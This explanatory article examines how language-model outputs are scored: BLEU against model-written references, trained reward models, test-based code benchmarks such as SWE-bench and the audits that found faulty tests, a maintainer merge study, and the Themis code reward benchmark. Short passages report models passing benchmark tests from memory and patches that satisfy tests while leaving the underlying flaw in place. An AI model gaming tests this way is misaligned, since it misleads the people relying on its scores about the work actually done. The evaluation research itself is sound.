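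BLEU's 74.2% is also less remarkable given that always choosing the longer answer scores 65.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so choosing by length alone gains about 15 points over guessing, compared with BLEU's 24. BLEU also accounts for length, with its brevity penalty. Chang and colleagues tested the penalty and the n-gram precision separately and found that neither reached high agreement on its own.

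ROUGE-L and BERTScore matched users' judgments about as often as BLEU did. This suggests that the good result came more from the references than from anything specific to BLEU.

### What makes a good reference

A strong model doesn't always write a good reference for BLEU. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the best models in the study, but using its references gave lower agreement than using Claude's. Gemini's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers to be scored, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, agreement tended to be lower when the difference in length was greater (correlation of −0.78).

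Chang and colleagues suggest that long texts contain so many unmatched n-grams that they obscure the useful differences between two answers. The brevity penalty may be another reason. Suppose two answers have 100 and 120 tokens. With a 450-token reference, the longer answer's penalty factor is more than twice the shorter one's (0.064 against 0.030). With a 160-token reference, it is only about 30% higher (0.72 against 0.55). So a very long reference makes BLEU behave more like a rule that picks the longer answer.

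Several references reduce this problem, because the penalty normally uses the one closest in length to the output.

In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer has a BLEU score of 0.18 and the other has 0.10. The better answer gets credit for the language headings and the number 6.1 (billion), which are both in the reference. They take this as a sign that BLEU can reward correct facts as well as formatting. They are right, but the number is a single token, so an answer with the right headings and the wrong number would lose very little.

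To see whether the result held across subjects, they scored a larger set of 18,219 pairs with Claude's answer as the only reference. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same result can be written in many ways. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" are equal but don't match as tokens.

BLEU did well on code in the sense that it often gave the higher score to the answer users had voted for. Users can vote without running either program, so an answer that looks like Claude's may well appeal to them even if it contains a bug.

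The comparison also favoured BLEU in some ways. The Chatbot Arena conversations date from 2023, so the references came from much better models than the answers did. Reward models have since improved a great deal, as the RM-Bench results for the smaller Skywork model and its successor show.

The study does not test an LLM judge, although a developer who can ask Claude to write a reference could also ask it which of the two answers is better. An LLM judge might well beat BLEU here, but it would have to judge every new pair, while a reference can be reused for any number of answers.

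### Training a model with BLEU as the reward

Reusable references matter most in training, where a program has to score thousands of outputs. Chang and colleagues found that the fastest version of BLEU took 0.0008 seconds per example, while the smaller reward model took 0.039 seconds, nearly 50 times as long. Writing references for 50,000 prompts with four commercial models cost about $350.

Earlier attempts to use BLEU as a reward often led to unstable training or worse text. Chang and colleagues tried again with newer language models and called their method BLEUBERI. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, BLEU scores them against a reference, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored above the average of the eight. The comparison runs used the same procedure with the smaller Skywork reward model in place of BLEU.

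They also trained models simply to imitate the references. The table shows the average score on four tests of general chatbot ability, all graded by the LLM judge GPT-4.1 mini.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitation, one pass | Imitation, as many steps as the reward runs | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
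| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training the larger Qwen model with BLEU as the reward produced a gain of 10.3 points, compared with 11.6 for the reward model. On the smaller Qwen model, BLEU did clearly worse, with a gain of 3.7 points compared with 6.1. On Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model, but neither helped much. A random reward produced no meaningful gain on the Qwen models, so BLEU was providing some useful information.

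The imitation results suggest that most of this information was in the references. With the same number of training steps, imitation did better than training with BLEU as the reward on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. Chang and colleagues warn that the methods are too different for a strictly fair comparison. Still, a developer who has good references may not need BLEU as a reward.

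The choice of training prompts also made a large difference. In smaller runs, training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 prompts where its initial BLEU scores were very low raised its average to 45.3. Random prompts gave 40.7, and prompts where its BLEU scores were already high gave 33.4, slightly worse than no training. The main runs therefore used the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores. Most were writing tasks, on which BLEU had agreed well with users' judgements.

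In the same smaller runs, the dataset's own references, partly written by people, gave the 45.3. Claude's references gave 42.4, and Gemini's gave only 34.6, almost no improvement. Gemini's were unsuitable because they averaged about 670 tokens, while the training cut off every answer at 512, so the model often couldn't match their length.

LLM judges have their own biases, so Chang and colleagues also ran a human comparison. Two co-authors who hadn't set up the test compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. One found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5%, and because the 52.5% includes ties, that result is compatible with a slight preference for either model. When both annotators had a clear preference, their agreement was only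 fair (kappa 0.34).

The BLEU-trained model did at least as well on facts as the one trained with the reward model. A program extracted the factual claims from each answer, checked them against web searches, and combined the share of supported claims with their number into one score. The BLEU-trained model scored 89.0 against 87.0 on one set of questions and 54.2 against 50.5 on questions about history. On a third set the scores were almost equal, but the BLEU-trained model's answers were about half as long, and a larger share of their claims were supported (63.9% against 56.0%).

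The model trained with the reward model also used formatting such as headings and bold text more often, in 91% of its answers compared with 71% for the BLEU-trained model. This fits the preference for polished answers that other researchers have found in reward models.

### Scorers trained for one task

Scorers that specialise in one task are another alternative to a general reward model, and Gehrmann tested two smaller or older ones against large general models. The table gives the full results of the translation test with CometKiwi, including results for German and for a second general model, Aya Expanse 32B. The figures are percentages of correct choices on the difficult pairs, where the human ratings were close.

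| Scorer | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi, with only 550 million parameters, clearly won on translations into Chinese and practically tied with Aya on translations into German. But it was the weakest on translations into English, and its 68% average was below GPT-4o's 72% and Aya's 71.5%. So the test shows that a small specialised metric can compete with a much larger model, but not that it is better overall. The general models were nearly perfect on easier pairs, so a comparison on those would have shown no difference.

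The other test provides stronger evidence for specialised training. SEAHORSE is a collection of over 100,000 human judgements of summaries in several languages. One of its questions is whether the source article supports what the summary says. Gehrmann compared several scorers with the human answers on 7,793 summaries:

- ROUGE-L had a Pearson correlation of 0.13 with the human judgements.
- Six LLM judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations between 0.42 and 0.50. They received the same instructions as the human raters.
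- The language model mT5, after training on a general task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had a correlation of 0.43.
- The same model, after training on SEAHORSE's own ratings, had a correlation of 0.59.

The two versions of mT5 had the same design and size, so the increase from 0.43 to 0.59 comes from the training data. Extra reasoning helped the LLM judges very little. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both had a correlation of 0.47.

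The specialised model's advantage at checking facts is less certain. The LLM judges matched the human label in 70% to 74% of cases, about as often as the human raters agreed with each other, so some of the specialised model's lead may come from learning these particular raters' habits. Gehrmann also mentions flaws in the ratings as a possible explanation, and notes that other researchers have found LLM judges better than specialised scorers in similar tests.

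ROUGE's 0.13 is a weak result, but the test didn't suit ROUGE, which compares a summary with a reference summary, while the raters compared it with the article. A correct detail that the reference leaves out lowers the ROUGE score, and an invented detail lowers it no more than a correct one does.

### What decides the contest

An overlap metric can compete with a reward model when its reference is clearly better than the outputs. The Stack Overflow study met this condition because its human answers were much better than anything a 125-million-parameter model could write. The Chatbot Arena study also met it, since models from 2025 wrote the references for answers from 2023. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the references were not clearly better than the best summaries, and ROUGE judged those summaries no better than chance.

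The lack of a stronger model to write references limits how far BLEU's good results carry over to today's best models. Developers would have to rely on human experts, whose references are expensive and may no longer be better than the model's outputs. BLEU with model-written references is more useful for a small model that is still learning from a larger one.

A reward model most needs training data that resembles what it will judge. mT5 improved a great deal when it was trained on ratings from the task it was judging. The Stack Overflow reward models were trained on data from the right website, but most of their comparisons seem to have been between human answers and obviously poor ones, which did little to prepare them for choosing among ten answers of similar quality.

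A developer who has a good reference and a reward model can use both. Chang and colleagues put BLEU and reward model scores on the same scale and averaged them. With a single reference from Claude, the average agreed with users more often than either score did alone. This can only happen if the two make different mistakes. For example, a reward model may overrate a well-formatted answer with a wrong number, while BLEU may give a low score to a correct answer in unusual words.

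## What does running the code show, and what does it miss?

Running generated code shows whether it gives the right results on the tested inputs. It identifies the correct program in cases where BLEU scores a wrong one higher, and it is now the main way to grade models on programming. But wrong code can pass tests that cover too little, and correct code can fail tests that expect a detail the task didn't specify. When maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed their tests, they would have rejected roughly half, even after adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

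BLEU scored the wrong line `return min(x, 0)` far above the correct `return x if x > 0 else 0`. One test reverses that ranking, because given 5, the correct line returns 5 and the wrong one returns 0. The tester has to know what the function should do, but not how a good programmer would write it.

### HumanEval and pass@k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each gives a function's name and a short description, and the model writes the rest. In one problem, the function must return the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. A program then runs the model's function against a set of tests, 7.7 per problem on average. The tests run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because generated code can damage the computer that runs it. The researchers wrote the problems by hand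 because their models had trained on much of the code-sharing site GitHub, where solutions to many published exercises are easy to find.

OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and GPT-3 solved none. Chen and colleagues also plotted the BLEU scores of Codex's answers to four randomly chosen problems. The scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily, so a rise in BLEU need not mean that more programs work.

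A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The paper therefore reports pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, the researchers generate n samples, count the c that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k samples that contain only failures. If 3 of 10 samples pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. There are 252 ways to select five of the ten samples, and 21 of them include no correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A model's score on the benchmark is the average over all problems.

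The paper shows that estimates of pass@5 are biased if they treat the observed 0.30 as the chance of success on every attempt, which here gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. If the chance really is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.83, but some batches of ten samples will contain one correct answer and others five. The biased method underestimates pass@5 on batches with few correct answers by more than it overestimates it on batches with many, so over many batches it averages only 0.76. The formula averages 0.83, even though it gives 0.92 for a batch with exactly three correct answers. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem, which also makes each estimate less noisy.

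A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 100 answers works. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the tests to pick an answer from 100 samples. When they picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, not much more than the 37.7% it solved with a single sample. For one Codex model, the best sampling temperature was low (0.2) for pass@1 but high (0.8) for pass@100, because more varied answers make it more likely that one of them works.

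### From single functions to whole projects

Most programming work is changing existing software. *SWE-bench* (2023) takes 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on an issue, in which a user reports a bug or asks for a feature, and the pull request (a proposed set of changes) that resolved it. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of edits). The best model of the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

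The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others passed before and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything they cover. The patch has to pass both sets of tests.

OpenAI found that some tasks in the collection were unfair or impossible, so in 2024 it had three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks. The 500 it kept became SWE-bench Verified, which developers then used to advertise nearly every new model. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

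### Wrong code that passes

A third way to turn negative numbers into zero is `return (x + abs(x)) / 2`. It returns 5.0 for 5 and 0.0 for −3. Python treats 5.0 and 5 as equal, so a test that compares values will pass. But a program that uses the result as a position in a list will crash, because Python doesn't accept 5.0 there.

SWE-bench can accept wrong fixes because its tests come from the original pull requests. Developers wrote those tests to check their own fixes and had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix a model might attempt. In 2023, the EvalPlus project added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval and a similar collection. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to SWE-bench Verified.

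The researchers had GPT-5 write new tests from the issue and the official fix, then add more for related lines of code that no test had reached. In a second stage, the model wrote incorrect patches that still passed the original tests, then wrote tests to catch them. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. These patches came from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, which are models that work in steps, reading files and running commands. UTBoost, in the table, is an earlier attempt to strengthen the same tests.

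| Added tests | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Passing patches rejected | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS, without 53 disputed tasks | 206 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.2 points |
| SWE-ABS, with those tasks repaired | 251 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points |

The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark, on which agents scored much lower to begin with, but its tests were no better. Scores on 150 of its tasks fell by an average of 16.5 points.

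In one example, the issue is how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original tests only use passwords that are already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches would fail if someone had set the password as a number.

But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that are numbers. Because SWE-ABS derives its tests from the official fix, it can penalise a patch for leaving out something nobody requested. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests themselves, found 53 tasks whose tests were tied too closely to the official fix, and repaired those tests.

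Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, compared each of 90 Django patches with its issue and the official fix. SWE-ABS had rejected 60 of the patches and accepted 30. Eight of the rejected patches were correct, and three of the accepted ones were wrong because they failed on inputs that even the stronger tests did not cover. Of the 55 wrong patches in total, 32 failed on behaviour that the issue may not require.

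A language model made that last judgement, and the sample covers a single project. Still, the result suggests that 19.8% is somewhat high if a patch only has to do what the issue says. If a competent programmer is also expected to think of cases the issue doesn't mention, the figure is probably about right. Tests probably cannot settle which standard is fair.

These mistakes are also hard to spot in review. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review the same patches, and the models could run the code and write their own tests. Even the best of the three, at its best setting, accepted 45% of the incorrect patches.

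### Correct code that fails

Tests can also reject correct code. This problem was found in SWE-bench Verified after scores stopped rising quickly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the original solution, and in 18.8% they checked for things the task description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

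One of the faulty tasks concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs but ignores the programmer's notes on data types. The developer's fix added a function named `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention it, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails before the first test runs. In another task, the original pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

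OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the issue from memory for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software has such an option. A model can therefore pass an unfair test from memory, which raises its score without any improvement in programming.

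The 59.4% applies only to the tasks the company picked because o3 had trouble with them. It comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, and the tasks that o3 solved reliably may also have faults. That leaves at most 418 tasks without a known fault. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 424 tasks, so it must have passed at least six of the faulty ones. It may have memorised what the tests required, or written code that happened to match.

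OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and software engineers reviewed them separately.

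| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Engineers per task | at least 6 | 5 |
| Faulty, according to engineers | about 82 | 249 |
| Faulty, according to agents and a researcher | – | 200 |
| Share of the whole benchmark | about 16% | 34% or 27% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and it no longer recommends the benchmark. The faults include overly strict tests, missing or misleading instructions, and tests that check so little that incomplete work passes. Engineers who reviewed the tasks named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents that reviewed them did so in 4.1%.

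A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers called 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482, so at least 105 of the passes came on tasks they called broken. Those passes might reflect tests that check too little, a remembered solution or a lucky choice of name, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. This would list the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests and the checks for leaked answers, and give a second score on a cleaned-up set of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* tries to avoid hidden requirements by having an AI agent follow instructions from experts and write tests to fit each submitted solution. A function can then have any sensible name, but the fairness of the grade depends on how well the agent writes the tests.

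### What maintainers would merge

Even fair and thorough tests wouldn't show whether a project wants the change. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which it asked this of four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

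The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. According to METR's breakdown, 265 had passed the automated grader. The others appear to be failed patches included as a check on the grader. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They decided whether to accept it or request changes, and gave their main reason.

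METR mixed 47 of the original human patches in with the models' patches. The projects had merged these human patches years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections must be due to differences of opinion or to standards that have changed since. To avoid penalising the models for such rejections, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. If a model passes the automated grader on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge its patch on 34%, its adjusted merge rate is 50%, and the gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 10.

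After this adjustment, the merge rates were on average 24.2 points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the automated scores and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

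The adjustment is less certain than METR's error margins indicate, because they leave out the uncertainty in the human acceptance rate. With 47 human patches, the real rate could easily be anywhere between 55% and 80%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap appeared in all three projects, but it ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where one person made all the decisions. It also appeared when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met.

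Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code or was of poor quality, for example if it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. The share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose with Opus 4, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality, while GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the recent Claude models.

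Some of the rejections are for bugs that the tests missed, as in SWE-ABS, and others have nothing to do with whether the code works. METR found that tests rarely made the opposite error of rejecting a good patch. When maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected one for only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's much higher figure comes from tasks selected because a good model kept failing them.

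The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. METR thinks that better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. But the maintainers had to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The projects' usual automatic checks also weren't available, which may have put both the models and the human contributors at a disadvantage.

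It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores (standard error 5.5), but the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated METR's study with the models of late 2026. The closest substitute is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Open-source maintainers wrote the previous version's criteria to capture what makes a change fit to merge, and the new version's criteria are stricter. A solution scores 0 if it fails an essential criterion, and otherwise its score is a weighted total. The table shows the results for six models.

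| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

These percentages suggest that writing code to a maintainer's standard is still difficult for models that pass most of SWE-bench. They are not merge rates, because a solution can earn partial credit, and the tasks are much larger than those METR used. The older version also did not show large differences between the models. SWE-2 ranked third of the six on that version and ranks last on the new one.

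Critics often complain that AI-written patches change more than they should. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* measured how many of the edits in 6,728 passing patches were needed to pass the tests. Only 47% of all edits were necessary, and 28% for GPT-6 Astra. But among edits to the code itself the share was 89%, so most of the surplus is probably material such as comments and documentation, which doesn't affect whether tests pass. Most of the models had a slightly higher share of necessary code edits than the developers who wrote the original fixes. An edit that isn't needed to pass the tests may also be a sensible precaution, so the measure has the same weaknesses as the tests.

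Better scores may not lead to more finished work either. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used a 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and five model upgrades in the programming tool Claude Code, and found that people did not get more work done when they had access to models with higher benchmark scores. The amount of work people finish depends on much besides the quality of the model's code, so this result does not settle how good the tests are.

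### Qualities that tests rarely cover

Replacing the faulty version above with `return (x + abs(x)) // 2`, which uses Python's whole-number division, would make the function correct for every whole number. The line `return max(x, 0)` gives the same results, so no test of those results can distinguish the two. But a colleague would understand `return max(x, 0)` at a glance and would have to work out what the first version does.

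Haider and Zimmermann analysed 19,450 comments on AI agents' pull requests and found that reviewers often raised documentation, style, structure, testing and security, as well as whether the code worked (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*). Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners and argue that a correct change can be hard to review if nobody explains the reasons for it or takes responsibility for it afterwards. Maintainability is even harder to measure, because the problems caused by a poor design may appear only when someone has to change the code a year later.

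Running code can measure its speed, but the tests that come with a change often don't. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by AI agents that were meant to make programs faster. Only one in nine included a test of speed. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered a clear gain, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so passing them didn't show that the change had made the program faster.

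A security test can confirm that one known attack no longer works, but an attacker will look for another. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches met both conditions. Some added a fragile check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying flaw in place. The six vulnerabilities were complex, so the success rate on ordinary security bugs may well be higher.

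Developers can write programs to check some of these qualities, such as a timer for speed or a scanner for known security mistakes. A person, an LLM judge or a reward model trained on code has to assess the rest.

### Tasks without anything to run

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) points out that execution-based scores work only for code that can run. A fragment from the middle of a program usually can't run on its own, and some code needs a particular machine, a company's private database or a paid service. Evaluators can sometimes build a stand-in for the missing part, but then the result also depends on how realistic the stand-in is.

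Programmers often ask a model for something other than code, such as why a program crashes, which of two designs will be easier to extend, or what a colleague's function does. A reply can also combine working code with a false explanation. Suppose a model answers the duplicates question with `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` and adds that the line works because dictionaries sort their keys. The code would pass every test of the task, but a beginner who believed the explanation might later rely on a dictionary to sort a list of names alphabetically.

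## How well do reward models judge code?

Most reward models can tell a correct solution to a short programming exercise from a buggy one, but they are much worse at judging whether code is fast, readable or secure. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested about fifty of them in *Themis*. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the best general models, scored the correct program higher in 87% of pairs, but scored the faster program higher in only 65%. Paul and colleagues also trained their own models on more varied examples, and the largest reached 92% overall. Its accuracy would probably be lower on code from elsewhere, since three quarters of the test pairs come from sources that also supplied training data.

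### Where code preferences come from

The easiest way to get labels is to run the code. A developer has a language model write several solutions to a problem, runs them on the same tests, and marks one that passes as better than one that fails.

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model AceCodeRM on pairs of programs, ranked by the share of tests each passed. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite existing programming questions and generate about 20 tests for each. Many of these tests were wrong, so they had a stronger coding model solve each question and discarded every test its solution failed. In each training pair, the better program passed more than 80% of the remaining tests and led the other by more than 40 percentage points. The worse program had to pass at least one test, which kept out programs that failed only because of a typing error or a missing package.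 This produced about 307,000 pairs.

A reward model trained on such pairs learns to predict test results, so it also learns any mistakes in the tests. If the stronger model misread a question, the filter kept only tests that matched that misreading. A program could also fail almost a fifth of its tests and still be preferred.

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard, counting a program as good only if it passed every test. Their data covered 24,000 problems with verified tests, mostly from programming contests. To see whether strictness helped, they also trained a version of the reward model that accepted programs passing more than 70% of the tests, then used each version to train a model to write code. The strict version led to an average score of 38.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for the lenient one. But the lenient version did better on two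 of the four, so this is weak evidence for strict labels. The quality of the tests seems to matter more. In another comparison, a reward model trained on pairs from machine-written tests led to a score of 11.6% on contest problems from the site Codeforces, compared with 16.0% for one trained on pairs from the verified tests.

A second source of labels is planted bugs. Paul and colleagues had a language model insert errors into accepted answers, for example by reversing a comparison, and used the original as the preferred version. The two versions are nearly identical, so a reward model has to learn to detect small differences. Planted bugs may differ from the ones that models make on their own, though.

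Commits, the changes that programmers save to a project's history, can provide evidence of qualities that tests can't measure, such as readability. For example, a programmer might replace `return (x + abs(x)) // 2` with the clearer `return max(x, 0)`, which then becomes the preferred version in a pair compared for readability. The main difficulty is that programmers often change several things at once, so it isn't always clear what a commit improved.

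The last source is people's choices. *CriterAlign* (2026) describes BigCodeReward, a benchmark in which people chose between two programs for tasks such as web design, games and diagrams. The examples include the output from running each program. These choices can teach a reward model which game people would rather play, but they are less likely to reveal a bug that appears only with unusual input.

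### The Themis benchmark

Themis-CodeRewardBench contains 8,866 pairs in eight programming languages: C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Each pair tests one of five criteria. About 61% of the pairs come from existing collections, such as contest programs before and after a bug fix, and the rest come from GitHub commits.

Paul and colleagues looked for single-file commits that a project had merged and not later reversed. They used a small classifier and search terms such as "memory leak" to find candidates for each criterion. Several language models then checked whether each change had one clear purpose, and a language model wrote a task that both versions of the code could plausibly answer.

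The table gives the percentage of pairs that five reward models ranked correctly. Athene-RM-70B had the best average of the existing models.

| Criterion | Pairs | Themis-RM-32B | Athene-RM-70B | Skywork-V2 (8B) | CodeScaler-8B | AceCodeRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 4,778 | 94.27 | 87.69 | 87.25 | 87.42 | 73.67 |
| Execution efficiency | 1,309 | 84.95 | 67.07 | 64.63 | 61.27 | 57.91 |
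| Memory efficiency | 289 | 95.16 | 77.16 | 71.63 | 72.32 | 40.48 |
| Readability and maintainability | 1,499 | 87.59 | 75.45 | 75.05 | 73.45 | 46.36 |
| Security | 991 | 94.55 | 78.30 | 74.97 | 73.26 | 49.55 |
| All pairs | 8,866 | 91.82 | 81.19 | 79.97 | 79.12 | 62.95 |

AceCodeRM-32B did worst of the five, although its developers trained it specifically for code. Its labels came only from test results, but so did those of CodeScaler, which averages 79%, so the labels can't be the whole explanation. The 7-billion-parameter version of AceCodeRM also did better than the 32B version, with 71%.

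Model size matters less than training data here. The smallest Themis model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 79.26%, about the same as the Skywork model with 8 billion.

### How Themis-RM learned

Paul and colleagues started from Qwen3 language models and trained them first on about 110,000 general preference pairs, then on about 350,000 pairs of code. If r₁ is the score of the better output and r₂ that of the worse one, the loss for a pair is

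−ln P − λ ln p(better output) + μ(r₁ + r₂)²

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first output is better, and λ and μ set the weight of the other two terms.

The second term rewards the model for still being able to write the better output, where p is the probability it gives to that text. This is meant to preserve its knowledge of code while it learns to score. The third term keeps the scores near zero, since the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between them. The published formula gives this term the opposite sign, which would reward extreme scores. This is probably a mistake, since Paul and colleagues describe the term as a way to limit such scores. Leaving out the extra terms lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 89.8% to 87.2%.

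Most training pairs also came with an instruction naming a single criterion, so the same model can score a program once for speed and again for readability.

Training on one criterion didn't transfer well to the others. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained only on correctness pairs, it got 90% of the correctness pairs right, but only 59% of the speed pairs and 62% of the readability pairs. When trained only on readability pairs, it reached 71% on readability, compared with 86% for the model trained on everything. So training on the different kinds of labels together helps, but a model learns little about speed from correctness labels alone.

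### How far to trust the 92%

Paul and colleagues took several precautions against testing their models on code from the training data. The training commits date from before March 2019 and the benchmark commits from June 2019 or later, and the two sets come from different projects. The researchers also removed training examples whose task shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark task.

The training and benchmark sets still have a lot in common. The same search terms, filters and language model prompts produced the commits in both, and commits supply 3,455 of the benchmark's pairs. Another 3,289 come from the test portions of RunBugRun, ECCO and Pie4Perf, three older collections whose training portions Themis-RM was trained on. The remaining 2,122 pairs come from collections that supplied no training data.

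The published scores for each collection make it possible to separate the two groups:

| Pairs | Number | Themis-RM-32B | Skywork-V2 (8B) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From sources also used in training | 6,744 | 91.0% | 77.4% | 13.6 points |
| From other sources | 2,122 | 94.5% | 88.1% | 6.4 points |
| From other sources, without the two easiest large collections | 770 | 86.6% | 70.5% | 16.1 points |

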